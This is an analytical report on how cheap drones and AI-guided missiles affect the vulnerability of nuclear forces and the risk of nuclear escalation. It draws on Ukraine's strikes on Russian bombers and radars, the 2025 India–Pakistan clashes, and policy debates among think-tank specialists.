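The United States has about 400 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), 140 bombers and 14 ballistic missile submarines, according to an official quoted by DroneXL (2026). A drone carrying a few kilograms of explosive could wreck some parts of such a force but barely damage others.

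| Part of the force | Could a small warhead disable it? | Attacker's main difficulty | Shown or conjecture? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers in the open | yes | getting drones near the base | shown |
| Warning radars | yes, with a hit on the antenna | distance and air defences | shown |
| Transmitters | probably | backup systems | conjecture |
| Mobile launchers | probably | finding them | shown only for conventional missiles |
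| Submarines in port | might delay sailing | strong hull | conjecture |
| Submarines at sea | no | finding and reaching them | conjecture |
| Silos | no | thick concrete and steel | no evidence of a threat |

Bombers are large, thin-skinned and often full of fuel. In June 2025, Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web showed that small drones launched from trucks can destroy them. Crews can save their bombers by taking off if they are warned in time, but a drone flying at 100 km per hour from a truck 5 km away arrives in three minutes.

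Losing bombers doesn't disarm a country that has other nuclear weapons. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation judged that the raid had not devalued Russia's deterrent, because hundreds of other delivery systems remained. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) counts 324 nuclear-armed ICBMs among them.

An early-warning radar can't be moved or hidden, and a country has only a few of them. If drones disable one, satellites can partly replace it, but China had only three early-warning satellites when CSIS published *Is the Hunt Back On?*, a study of recent attacks on strategic weapons.

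Transmitters are similarly exposed. China sends orders to both its attack and missile submarines through the same very low frequency stations on the coast. Talmadge points out that these stations are large, fixed and easy to locate from their own signals. Destroying them would help the US Navy in a conventional battle, but would also cut China off from its missile submarines. Backups reduce this danger. Russia, for example, keeps missiles at Yurya that carry a transmitter instead of a warhead and can broadcast launch codes.

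A mobile missile relies on being hard to find, because a small explosion could probably disable the truck that carries it. American pilots had great trouble finding Iraq's Scud launchers in 1991. In June 2025, however, Israel said it had destroyed 120 Iranian launchers, a third of the force, and prevented a planned barrage of 1,000 missiles. CSIS attributes this success to years of spying and to drones smuggled into Iran, combined with conventional air strikes, so the campaign doesn't show what cheap drones could do alone. China's mobile ICBMs would be easiest to hit in peacetime, when they sit in known garrisons. More would survive if China had already moved them to underground sites in a crisis.

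Submarines are safest at sea. In port, a small warhead would be unlikely to sink one, but it could damage the submarine's masts, an open missile hatch or the cranes that load it. In *The Standstill Conundrum*, Gottemoeller (2021) suggested that new sensors and data analysis might one day expose both mobile missiles and submarines at sea, but this remains conjecture. China's missile submarines are already vulnerable because they are much noisier than American and Russian ones, and China normally has only one of its six on patrol.

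Cheap drones are too weak to destroy missile silos. The Heritage Foundation (2026) judges that American ICBMs in silos would survive anything short of multiple strikes with high-yield nuclear warheads.

### A missile that carries either warhead

Even an attacker who wants to avoid nuclear targets can find it hard to do so with China's DF-26, a truck-launched ballistic missile that can reach Guam. Crews can reportedly swap its conventional warhead for a nuclear one very quickly. The older DF-21 has separate nuclear and conventional versions, which different brigades seem to operate, although the brigades share bases. By contrast, destroying any DF-26 launcher, even one carrying a conventional warhead, may reduce China's nuclear force.

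In a war over Taiwan, the United States would have strong reasons to attack these launchers, because they threaten its aircraft carriers and its base on Guam. Suppose it sends 100 cheap AI-guided cruise missiles after them. Engineers can train the software to recognise the truck, but a camera can't show whether the missile on it has a nuclear warhead. Every launcher destroyed would reduce China's regional nuclear force, even if none carried a nuclear warhead at the time. Chinese commanders would know how many launchers they had lost, but not whether the United States planned to attack more.

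American commanders would face a similar problem. If China launched a DF-26 toward Guam, they probably couldn't tell whether its warhead was nuclear or conventional until it arrived.

Talmadge suggests China may want this ambiguity because it could deter attacks on the missile, though other specialists doubt the ambiguity is deliberate. Losing every DF-26 wouldn't disarm China, which also has ICBM brigades far west of any fighting over Taiwan. Talmadge accepts this but doubts it would comfort Chinese leaders who were losing radars and contact with their submarines at the same time.

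### What do cheapness and AI change?

Armies could already attack bombers and radars, but cheap drones let many more groups do it. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons or heavy bombers, yet it destroyed some of Russia's bombers in a 2025 drone raid. A smaller state or an armed group could try the same, perhaps during a crisis between two nuclear powers, and each power might blame the other. Nobody has yet caused a nuclear crisis this way, but after the 2025 raid, CSIS's *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?* warned that Russia might make nuclear threats if it believed Western countries had been involved.

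Drones also let an attacker hide the launch site close to the target, as Ukraine and Israel have done. Russia had moved its bombers far from Ukraine for safety, but the distance didn't protect them.

Cheap weapons could also lengthen target lists. A commander with a few hundred Tomahawks will save them for the most important targets, but one with thousands of cheap missiles can also attack secondary radars, transmitters and parked aircraft, some of which may have a nuclear role. AI targeting software could add to the risk by proposing targets faster than analysts can check them. This is an inference from how commanders ration scarce weapons, and no war between nuclear powers has tested it.

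The American missile shortage may help protect China's nuclear forces. CSIS argues that the United States would struggle to disarm China partly because it would need Tomahawks and JASSMs that a war might already have used up. Cheap cruise missiles would ease that constraint, although those now on order couldn't reach silo fields deep inside China.

The greatest uncertainty is whether AI will make mobile launchers easier to find. Suppose a country has N launchers, an attacker has a chance f of finding each one in time, and it has a chance d of destroying each one it finds. The number that survive is, on average,

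N × (1 − f × d).

If an attacker finds 30 percent of 100 launchers and destroys half of those it finds, 85 survive. If it uses enough cheap drones to destroy 90 percent of those it finds, 73 survive, and even destroying all of them would leave 70. But if better searching also lets it find 90 percent of the launchers, only 19 survive. Cheap drones therefore matter much less than better searching, unless the drones themselves do the searching. To do that, they would have to stay over enemy territory for hours, and CSIS doubts that American drones could do so in a war with China without control of the air.

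Nineteen nuclear missiles could still destroy many cities, so a sensible attacker might not strike even after a very good search, but the defender may still worry. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, write that AI surveillance and swarms of long-range drones could put mobile missiles and submarines at "some additional risk". A government that fears this might prepare to launch its missiles as soon as it is warned of an attack, which would make a false alarm more dangerous. Trinkunas and Lin also note that the new weapons used in Ukraine have not so far contributed to nuclear escalation.

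### Why would anyone choose nuclear war?

Matthew Kroenig and Mark Massa think entanglement theorists have skipped the most important step in their argument, explaining why a leader who was losing nuclear weapons to conventional attack would decide to fire the rest. They raise this objection in *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?* (2021), a brief for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank.

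They call "use it or lose it" a false dilemma. A leader in this position could negotiate, surrender, retaliate with conventional or cyber weapons, send submarines to sea or hide mobile missiles. Almost any of these would be better than a nuclear attack on a country that could absorb it and strike back, because such an attack would invite the disaster the leader feared.

Kroenig and Massa argue that a limited nuclear strike doesn't solve the problem for a state that is losing its nuclear weapons. Such a strike frightens an enemy mainly because a larger one might follow, and a state in this position can't easily make that threat. Its enemy might respond by destroying the rest of its weapons. Kroenig and Massa add that if a secure American second-strike force deters nuclear attack at other times, it should also deter one in this case.

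They also doubt that China could act on such pressure, because it has pledged not to use nuclear weapons first, the party leadership keeps tight control of the warheads, and its early-warning system is weak. Even if a government feared that an approaching bomber was carrying nuclear weapons, it could not identify the bomber, decide to respond and fire a missile before the bomber arrived. A bomber first seen 100 km away and flying at 1,000 km per hour would arrive in about six minutes.

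Entanglement may even make nuclear war less likely. China's many dual-purpose missiles give an attacker more targets to destroy, which makes a disarming strike harder. An enemy may avoid attacking these missiles for fear of escalation. A state whose forces are weakening may also become more willing to make peace.

Kroenig and Massa also cite past incidents that didn't lead to nuclear use. American bombers of types that could carry nuclear weapons flew conventional raids in the Korean War, and the Soviet Union shot down some that were flying reconnaissance missions. India used nuclear-capable Mirage aircraft against Pakistani forces in 1999 and 2019. In Iraq, Saddam Hussein didn't use his chemical weapons even after the United States wrecked the country's command system in 1991.

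An article published by Arcanum in reply to Talmadge puts the odds of her scenario "somewhere between nil and zero". It argues that a war between the United States and China would be fought mainly at sea, and that she exaggerates how quickly American forces would attack the Chinese mainland.

### What the sceptics leave open

Kroenig and Massa make a strong case that a government is unlikely to respond to conventional losses with a deliberate, all-out nuclear attack, but their case is weaker against the slower process that Acton describes. They suggest that a threatened government could instead put bombers on alert, disperse mobile missiles or make veiled nuclear threats. *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) warns that an enemy could mistake these same steps for preparations to attack. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how the enemy would respond,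 since both think a threatened government would probably take such steps first.

The six-minute argument applies to a single approaching aircraft. The damage that worries Talmadge would build up over days or weeks, which leaves plenty of time to decide on a nuclear strike. The historical cases are also a weak test of the theory, because most of them involve nuclear-capable aircraft flying conventional missions, not attacks that destroyed a large part of a country's nuclear force. Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Kroenig and Massa acknowledge that nuclear powers have never fought a large war with each other that could test the idea.

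They also say that an irrational leader might launch a nuclear attack for any reason. But a rational leader could also wrongly conclude that an attack was coming, and damage to warning radars makes this mistake more likely because it removes information that could show there was no attack.

In official documents, governments take the danger more seriously than the sceptics do. In a 2019 report quoted in Defense News' *Why the Pentagon must think harder about inadvertent escalation*, the Pentagon said that attacks on Chinese command centres could "generate nuclear use-or-lose pressures". In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of nuclear policy, the US threatened a possible nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on its own nuclear command systems. Kroenig and Massa find that threat hard to believe, but a government that makes it can hardly assume that an enemy would ignore similar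 attacks.

Strains within the Russian military may be a larger source of danger than entanglement, the mixing of nuclear and conventional forces. *Pathways to Disaster* (van Hooft, Ellison and Sweijs, 2023) rated four routes to inadvertent escalation with Russia and found a large increase in risk from such strains but only a limited increase from entanglement.

A drone raid on a few bombers or radars is very unlikely to cause nuclear use by itself, especially if the country attacked still has hundreds of missiles. The risk is greater for a country with a small arsenal that is also losing the war, because both the threat to its arsenal and the prospect of defeat would give its leaders reason to consider using nuclear weapons.

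### Protecting nuclear forces

The simplest way to protect bombers from drones is to park them under a roof. Even a light shelter may stop a small drone, and a concrete one can withstand much more, though a hangar large enough for a heavy bomber is expensive. CSIS argues that sheltering American bombers would make both sides safer, because it would help the bombers survive without making it harder for China to retaliate.

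Spreading out bombers and missiles makes them harder to destroy in one raid, but doing so suddenly in a crisis can look like preparation for war. A country can reduce this risk by moving them regularly in peacetime, so that the enemy is used to seeing them move.

Bases also need defences that work at short range with almost no warning. In *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay republished by Kritik Bakis, former US arms control negotiator Rose Gottemoeller argues that these defences should be cheap and plentiful, like Ukraine's. CSIS puts as much weight on training and the legal authority to stop a drone as on equipment. An official at US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear force, told reporters that the command was working on both policy and equipment.

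Separating nuclear from conventional forces would address the confusion more directly. CSIS's *Surveillance, Situational Awareness, and Warning at the Conventional-Strategic Interface* explains that nuclear warning systems were once largely separate. An enemy had little reason to attack them in a conventional war, because doing so wouldn't have helped it win and would have looked like the start of a nuclear attack. Rebuilding that separation would be difficult. Acton and colleagues expect Russia to balk at the cost, and China may not want to give up any protection its conventional missiles get from being hard to tell apart from nuclear ones. The United States could build communications for nuclear use only, or replace a few excellent radars and satellites with many simpler ones, but Acton sees drawbacks in both.

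Governments could also agree not to attack certain sites. India and Pakistan already exchange lists of nuclear facilities every New Year's Day and promise not to strike them. Gottemoeller would like a wider pledge that covers military nuclear sites. This could work for warhead stores, which play no part in conventional fighting, but it is much harder for bombers and missiles that are also used in conventional war. Ukraine would have little reason to spare Russian bombers that launch conventional missiles at its cities, and if China listed its DF-26 missile bases, it would be asking the United States not to attack some of China's most dangerous conventional weapons.

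Acton and colleagues also propose that Russia and the United States notify each other before massing ships or aircraft armed with cruise missiles within range of the other's nuclear forces. Missiles hidden in shipping containers would make such an agreement very hard to verify. Governments can also take precautions on their own. Acton wants a senior Pentagon official to review war plans for the risk of unintended escalation. That review could include the target lists loaded into AI-guided weapons, and engineers could program the weapons not to attack near known warhead stores. But this safeguard could fail if jamming blocks satellite navigation and the weapon can't determine its location.

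## What happened when drones struck nuclear-related targets?

Since December 2022, Ukraine has attacked Russian bombers, two missile-warning radars and a factory that makes nuclear missiles. Some of these attacks seem to meet the conditions Russia had published for using nuclear weapons, but Russia has not used any. Analysts disagree about how reassuring that is.

### When Russia says it may use nuclear weapons

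Russia set out its conditions for using nuclear weapons in a policy document in June 2020 and replaced it with a broader one in November 2024. Both documents permit nuclear use without requiring it, and leave the decision to the president.

| Situation | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missiles on their way to Russia or its allies | listed | listed |
| Nuclear, chemical or biological attack on Russia or its allies | listed | listed, and extended to Russian forces abroad |
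| Attack on sites whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response | listed | listed |
| Conventional attack | if it threatens the existence of the state | if it critically threatens the sovereignty or territory of Russia or Belarus |
| Massed air attack crossing the border | not listed | listed, including cruise missiles and drones |

The last condition is the most relevant to cheap weapons. The 2024 document doesn't define how many drones make an attack "massed" or require that the drones threaten Russia's nuclear forces. On a literal reading, Ukraine has met this condition many times. Russia says it destroyed 1,441 Ukrainian drones in a single night in November 2026.

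Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, more or less conceded this in an article that month. He wrote that Ukraine and its allies had already created situations in which the doctrine allowed the use of nuclear weapons, but that Russia had seen no "direct necessity" for it. The Institute for the Study of War considers his threats part of a Kremlin campaign to frighten Western governments into restraining Ukraine, according to *Кремль використовує ядерну риторику, щоб змусити Захід зупинити українські удари* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of its analysis.

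President Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, has been more reassuring. In October he said that Russia was not thinking about using nuclear weapons and urged Europeans to restrain their emotions, according to RIA Novosti's *Россия не думает над использованием ядерного оружия, заявил Песков* (2026). On 5 December, after the Financial Times quoted a former Kremlin official describing an alleged intention to use them, Peskov advised people to go by what serving officials say, according to RIA Novosti's *Песков прокомментировал сообщения о якобы намерении России применить ЯО* (2026). Both Peskov and Medvedev speak for effect, so their threats and denials are weak evidence of what Putin would do. But Medvedev's article does show that Russian officials don't treat the published conditions as automatic triggers.

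### Bomber bases, 2022 and 2023

On 5 December 2022 drones exploded at two air bases deep inside Russia, Engels-2 on the Volga and Dyagilevo south-east of Moscow. Both bases house nuclear-capable bombers, and Russia was using its bombers to launch conventional cruise missiles at Ukraine. The Russian defence ministry said Soviet-made jet drones had killed three servicemen and slightly damaged two aircraft. The drones were probably Tu-141s, a reconnaissance model from the 1970s that Ukraine had turned into a crude cruise missile. Another attack on Engels three weeks later killed three more people.

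Russia fired about 70 missiles at Ukraine on the day of the first attack, but it had probably planned the raid beforehand. It had been bombarding Ukrainian power stations since October, and a raid of that size takes more than a few hours to prepare. Two days after the attack, Putin said that the risk of nuclear war was growing, but that Russia had "not gone mad".

In July and August 2023, Ukraine destroyed several Tu-22M3 bombers, which can carry nuclear weapons but have a shorter range than the bombers Russia counts in its strategic force. CSIS describes the Russian defence ministry's statements about these losses as unremarkable.

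### Two warning radars, May 2024

On 22 May 2024 Ukrainian drones attacked a more sensitive target, a site at Armavir in southern Russia with two radars that detect incoming nuclear missiles. Satellite images showed damage to at least one of them. A few days later Ukraine attacked another early-warning radar at Orsk, about 1,500 km from Ukrainian-held territory. Images showed signs of fire around the site but no damage to the radar, according to *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars* (Liang, 2024).

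A Ukrainian intelligence source told Reuters that both radars monitored Ukrainian forces in the south. James Acton, the Carnegie specialist on entanglement discussed in the previous section, checked this against the radars' positions and the curvature of the earth. He found that the Armavir radar could detect Ukrainian ballistic missiles only over a narrow area that includes Crimea, and would rarely detect drones or aircraft. The Orsk radar faces Kazakhstan and could hardly have helped Russia against Ukraine. Ukraine therefore had a weak military reason to attack Armavir and almost none to attack Orsk.

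The United States told Ukraine that it was concerned. On 3 June Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, warned of an "asymmetrical response" and accused Washington of failing to prevent the attacks.

Russia's 2020 conditions for using nuclear weapons, then still in force, covered attacks on sites that a nuclear response depends on. Acton (2024) wrote in *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition* that the radar strike was exactly this kind of attack, but that the threat should be taken "seriously rather than literally". Russia's warning system has some spare coverage, so losing one radar probably didn't weaken it much. Acton worried more that Russia would expect further attacks, or would believe that Washington had ordered this one in preparation for a nuclear war. Even then, he expected Russia to make threats or raise its nuclear alert level before it considered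 using a weapon.

Russia loosened its nuclear doctrine that November, but the radar attacks probably weren't the main reason. The doctrine already allowed nuclear use after attacks that could disrupt a nuclear response, and that condition hardly changed. The new conditions covered conventional attacks, drones, and non-nuclear states backed by nuclear powers. Putin signed the document just after the United States let Ukraine fire American ballistic missiles into Russia.

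### Operation Spider's Web, June 2025

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, launched 117 FPV drones from trucks it had smuggled close to Russian air bases. The drones struck four bases, two of them more than 1,000 miles from Ukraine. Russia said it had repelled an attack in a fifth region, Amur, near the Chinese border.

Estimates of the damage vary. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft. The defence publisher Jane's confirmed about half that number, according to missile specialist Fabian Hoffmann's *Did Ukraine Undermine Russia's Strategic Deterrent?* in Missile Matters. *Beyond borders, Below Thresholds* (Gough, 2025), from the Open Nuclear Network, which studies nuclear risks, gives a lower figure.

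| Count from | Aircraft | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian government | 41 | aircraft hit, at least 13 of them destroyed |
| Jane's | at least 22 | heavily damaged or destroyed |
| Gough | about 15 | struck |
| CSIS, from early images | at least 14 | damaged or destroyed, including 11 bombers |

The Ukrainian figure could fit the others if it includes aircraft with holes too small to show in a satellite image, but Ukraine also had a reason to report a high number. President Zelensky's claim that the raid hit 34 percent of Russia's missile-carrying bombers is harder to defend. CSIS lists 126 bombers, and 34 percent of those would be 43, more than all the aircraft Ukraine later said it had hit, some of which were not bombers.

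Major Western news outlets repeated the inflated Ukrainian figure before analysts had checked it. Gough warns that after a more serious attack, an exaggerated report could put a government under pressure to escalate before anyone corrected it.

AI guidance played a part, but it is hard to say how large. CSIS writes that drones "independently located and struck targets" with software trained to recognise Russian aircraft. The SBU said that people flew the drones remotely and software took over when a drone lost its signal. The operators controlled the drones through Russia's mobile phone network. If each damaged aircraft took only one successful drone, between 12 and 35 percent of the 117 drones succeeded, depending on which count of damaged aircraft is used. Nobody has published how many of those hits came after the software took over. A parked bomber is an easy target for a human pilot with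 a working link, so the raid would probably have done serious damage without AI.

The effect on Russia's nuclear force was small. Eight of the 11 bombers in the CSIS count were Tu-95s, from a strategic nuclear bomber force of about 65. CSIS assigns 586 of Russia's 2,832 strategic warheads to that force. If the warheads are spread evenly among the bombers, the raid removed the aircraft for

8 / 65 × 586 ≈ 72 warheads,

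or about 2.5 percent of the total. Hoffmann assumes heavier losses of about 20 bombers, but he also considers the damage to Russia's conventional bombing more important. Some of the aircraft had fuel in their tanks, so Russia had probably been about to use them. The same aircraft and crews fly both nuclear and conventional missions, which makes the bombers a clear example of entanglement.

Russia's public reaction was muted. Ryabkov urged the United States and Britain to prevent further escalation, and Putin told President Trump that he would respond. On 6 June Russia attacked Ukraine with more than 400 drones and about 40 missiles, and the Russian defence ministry called the attack a response to Ukrainian "terrorist acts". But Russia had sent 472 drones the night before Spider's Web, so the retaliation is hard to distinguish from the attacks it was already making. Russia also moved bombers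 farther away. CSIS found no public sign that Russia had changed its nuclear posture.

CSIS's claim that the raid met the doctrine's condition on attacks that disrupt nuclear forces is debatable, because losing the aircraft that carry 2.5 percent of the warheads would hardly stop Russia from retaliating. The new condition on massed drones fits even less well, because the drones took off inside Russia and never flew across the border. The doctrine therefore did not clearly cover the most damaging drone attack on Russia's bombers, even though Russia had updated it seven months earlier to mention drones.

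### The strikes of 2026

Ukraine continued its attacks, now with weapons that could reach their targets from its own territory. On the night of 20 February 2026, Flamingo cruise missiles hit a workshop at the Votkinsk plant, about 1,000 km east of Moscow. The plant makes two of Russia's main nuclear missiles, the land-based Yars and the submarine-launched Bulava. It also makes the Iskander-M ballistic missiles that Russia fires at Ukrainian cities, so Ukraine had an obvious conventional reason to attack it. By November the Russians had demolished the workshop, according to Militarnyi's *Votkinsk Plant Workshop in Russia, Damaged by Flamingo Missiles, Was Completely Demolished* (2026).

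The Flamingo is a Ukrainian-made missile with a warhead of about a tonne, so this attack is evidence of what a large domestic missile can do to a factory, but it is little evidence of what small drones can do. The attack also threatened Russia's production of new missiles, but not the missiles it had already deployed.

Long-range drones then hit two Tu-95 bombers at Engels. One lost its tail on 19 July, and satellite images confirmed it was effectively destroyed (Dubovyk, 2026, *Satellite Photos Confirm Destroyed Russian Tu-95 Bomber at Engels Base*). Another lost much of its right wing on 28 August. Engels is about 800 km from Ukrainian-held territory, and the drones can fly about 2,000 km. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Knocks Out Two of Russia’s Irreplaceable Tu-95 Strategic Bombers* relays a Telegraph report that the SBU used the extra range to fly around Russian air defences. Justin Bronk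 of RUSI told the Telegraph that Russia could no longer defend any one site as densely as before, "even something as important as Engels".

Russia stopped building the Tu-95 in 1992, so these losses are permanent. Adding the eight Tu-95s in the CSIS count for Spider's Web brings the total to ten out of 58, though Russia may have repaired some of the aircraft damaged in 2025.

In November Ukraine said it had hit three MiG-31s and two other aircraft at Savasleyka, about 420 miles from the border. The MiG-31 carries the Kinzhal, a missile that can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead. Russia did not comment. Ukraine didn't name the weapon, but Russian bloggers guessed that it had used jet-powered drones or Neptune cruise missiles, according to *Map Shows Long Range Ukraine Strike That Damaged Five Jets* (Cole, 2026). Russia had tried to protect the aircraft by painting decoys on the tarmac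 and piling tyres on the real ones.

Earlier that month Ukraine's air force spokesman, Yurii Ihnat, had said that Russia was moving its bombers again to keep them out of reach. In UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Strikes Put Russia’s Strategic Bomber Fleet on the Run*, Ihnat says the bombers can still return to European Russia within half a day to prepare for an attack. Russia has therefore made its bombers less convenient to use but has not given up using them in the war.

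### Drones between India and Pakistan, May 2025

Unlike Ukraine, India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons, and in May 2025 they attacked each other with drones on a large scale for the first time. Gunmen had killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir in April. India blamed Pakistan, and on 7 May it bombed what it called militant camps in Pakistan.

Over the next few days both countries sent drones across the border. India said Pakistan had launched 300 to 400 in one night against 36 places, partly to probe Indian air defences. India attacked Pakistani air defence radars with Harops, Israeli-made one-way attack drones that cost far more than a Shahed.

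The most dangerous attacks were missile strikes. On 10 May India struck several Pakistani air bases, including Nur Khan, which is close to the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the authority that controls those weapons, but the defence minister denied that any meeting took place. A ceasefire began that day.

The fighting shows that two nuclear powers can exchange hundreds of drones without using nuclear weapons. It is weaker evidence that drones keep a conflict limited, because the two countries went from drones to missile attacks on major air bases within about three days, and we don't know what would have happened if the ceasefire had failed. The drones were not aimed mainly at nuclear forces, so we can learn little from this case about attacks like those on Engels or Armavir.

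### What does Russia's restraint prove?

Mark Massa, whose paper with Matthew Kroenig appeared in the previous section, had long argued that conventional attacks on nuclear forces don't automatically lead to uncontrollable nuclear escalation. A few days after Spider's Web, he wrote for the Atlantic Council that the raid supported this view. The later attacks strengthen his case. But he also thinks a state might well use nuclear weapons to stop an operation that could destroy a large part of its arsenal.

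Few serious entanglement theorists hold the view Massa criticizes. Acton called nuclear use an unlikely response to the radar strikes when they happened, and Talmadge had earlier described the risk in a US-China war as very low. Their theories also allow for Russia making threats and moving bombers, as it did. Russia's restraint is therefore stronger evidence against the crudest version of the theory than against theirs.

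Acton had warned in 2024 that an uneventful outcome would not prove the attack had been safe. He considers even a small increase in the likelihood of nuclear war unacceptable because such a war would be so destructive. Massa is right that the risk was lower than many commentators feared, but Ukraine's allies can't judge from that alone whether it was low enough.

In her Foreign Affairs essay, Rose Gottemoeller sees the same raid as a defeat for nuclear deterrence. Russia had long said that a conventional attack on its strategic forces could provoke a nuclear response, yet Ukraine attacked anyway. If she is right, each attack that Russia leaves unanswered makes its next threat less believable, and Russian leaders might then do something more drastic to restore their credibility.

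Russia has issued well over a hundred nuclear threats since February 2022, according to *Reading Russia's Nuclear Threats* (Stulberg, 2026). Stulberg warns that the damage from many small attacks on strategic forces could add up until a preventive nuclear strike seemed worth the risk. He also thinks that if Russia's neighbours buy large numbers of cheap long-range missiles, Russia may feel more pressure to use nuclear weapons early in a war. Nothing Russia has done so far confirms this, but if pressure were building slowly, Russia's behaviour would look much like restraint until the pressure reached its limit.

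The choice of target is a simpler explanation for Russia's behaviour. Hoffmann points out that bombers make up only about a tenth of Russia's strategic delivery vehicles, and Russia probably doesn't expect them to survive a nuclear war. It relies on submarines and mobile missiles to retaliate. Hoffmann therefore thinks that destroying a missile submarine in port would be a much bigger step. Gough agrees, and worries that Ukraine will wrongly conclude from Spider's Web that Russia would also tolerate attacks on submarines or missile bases.

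The attacker may matter even more than the target. According to CSIS, Russia reacted mildly when Ukraine hit nuclear-capable bombers with its own drones, but more threateningly after the radar attacks, which it blamed on Washington. Russia sent its clearest nuclear signal in November 2024, after Ukraine had fired Western missiles at *conventional* targets. It launched the Oreshnik, a new missile that can carry nuclear warheads, at Ukraine with a conventional payload. If CSIS is right about this pattern, Russia's mild reaction to Ukrainian drones is weak evidence of how it would react to American ones.

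### How much can five cases show?

The attacks on Russia fall into five groups: the bases in December 2022, the bombers in 2023, the radars in 2024, Spider's Web in 2025 and the strikes of 2026. None led to nuclear use. Suppose that each group had the same chance r of causing it, and that the outcomes were independent. The chance of seeing no nuclear use in all five would be

(1 − r)⁵.

| Chance of nuclear use each time (r) | Chance of none in five |
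|---|---|
| 1% | 95% |
| 10% | 59% |
| 45% | 5% |
| 90% | 0.001% |

By the usual 95 percent standard, five quiet outcomes can't rule out any rate up to about 45 percent, so the count by itself proves little. This doesn't mean the risk was near 45 percent. Almost nobody thought so beforehand, and there were good reasons to expect restraint.

The five quiet outcomes refute the idea that escalation is nearly automatic, since they would almost never occur if the rate were 90 percent. But they barely help to distinguish a 1 percent risk from a 10 percent one. Someone who began by thinking those two rates equally likely should now put the odds at about 62 to 38 in favour of the lower one. The difference matters if the attacks continue, because over 30 more attacks, a 1 percent risk per attack gives a 26 percent chance of nuclear use, and a 10 percent risk gives 96 percent.

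Counting the 2026 strikes one by one instead of in groups, including an earlier attack on Savasleyka in August, gives nine cases and lowers the limit only to 28 percent. Bringing it below 1 percent would take about 300 independent attacks without nuclear use.

The cases aren't independent either. They involve the same war, the same two governments and the same Russian president, who may have made one basic decision about how to treat such attacks and kept to it. If the five groups amount to only two independent tests, the limit rises to 78 percent.

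Ukraine also had reasons to pick targets that it expected Russia to tolerate, and none of these attacks hit a missile silo or a missile submarine. A record made up of attacks that leaders thought they could get away with will make attacks on nuclear-related targets look safer than they are in general. If past success makes Ukraine bolder, that success will become a worse guide to the next attack.

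In February 2025 the Open Nuclear Network asked about 15 specialists to estimate the chance that Ukraine would deliberately damage a Russian ballistic missile or a nuclear-capable launch platform by the end of 2026. They said 23 percent, the highest figure for any nuclear or radiological scenario they considered. If bombers count as launch platforms, such an attack happened within four months. The network did not report a separate estimate of the chance that Russia would respond with nuclear weapons.

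The attacks on Russia are a particularly weak guide to a war between the United States and China. Russia lost a small part of a very large nuclear force over several years, and Ukraine had no nuclear weapons to follow up with. China has a smaller force and would be losing parts of it within weeks, while the United States could follow up with a nuclear strike.

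## Do uncrewed weapons and AI targeting make leaders readier to fight?

Cheap uncrewed weapons might add to nuclear danger by making leaders more willing to start a fight or widen one, or by helping them keep one going for longer. There is little evidence that they make leaders more willing to start fights or able to prolong them. As for widening a fight, experiments suggest that losing a drone provokes less retaliation than losing a crew.

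### Starting a fight

A leader who sends crewed aircraft on a raid has to consider that pilots may be killed or captured. UNIDIR (2023), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, warns that armed drones may lower the political threshold for using force because they make it look less risky. The public seems to reason similarly. In 2016 CNAS surveyed experts and ordinary people about sending aircraft into a contested area, and published the results as *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force* (2017). Almost 70 percent were willing to send drones, according to AFCEA's *Drone Use Influences Choice to Start or Escalate Conflicts*. But flying a drone over disputed territory is a much smaller step than starting a war, and survey respondents don't face the consequences of their choices.

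*Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a dissertation from the graduate school of RAND, an American research organisation, models a confrontation between two major powers over a third country. It finds that autonomous weapons could make war more likely by improving an attacker's chance of success, lowering the economic cost of fighting, or raising the political benefits. Each effect would be small, and none is certain.

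A simplified version of this reasoning shows why the result depends on who has the weapons. Suppose a leader attacks only if

p × B > C,

where p is the chance of winning, B is the value of winning and C is the cost of the war. If p is 40 percent, B is 100 and C is 50, the leader stays at home. If cheap drones cut the cost to 35, the leader attacks. But if the defender has drones too and they reduce the chance of winning to 30 percent, the leader stays at home again.

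The dissertation also tested whether robotic weapons would make Russians more supportive of a military intervention, and found no significant effect. Moral arguments mattered more. It was finished in August 2023, so it can't reflect what Russians have learned about drone warfare since then. Russia did not need cheap drones to start the largest war of recent years. It invaded Ukraine with tanks and crewed aircraft, months before it fired its first Shahed drone.

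### Losing a drone and losing a crew

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia took no visible action. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, tested whether losing a drone still provokes a weaker response than losing a crewed aircraft when everything else about the crisis is identical.

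He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams. Each team was told that a fictional country had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of a US ally, and had 30 minutes to write a response plan for a senior commander. The aircraft was a Predator drone for four of the teams, and for the other three it was a crewed plane lost with all four people on board.

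All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes. None of the four that lost a drone did, preferring diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for future flights or a show of force. "We are not going to war over a Predator," said one Army officer. Seven teams is a small sample, but if the type of aircraft had made no difference, there would have been only a 1 in 35 chance that the three teams that chose strikes were the same three that lost a crew.

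Lin-Greenberg then gave 158 American officers a similar scenario in a survey. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived. President Trump reasoned similarly in 2019, after Iran shot down a $130 million Navy drone. He pointed out that nobody had been on board, and the United States responded with a cyberattack instead of air strikes.

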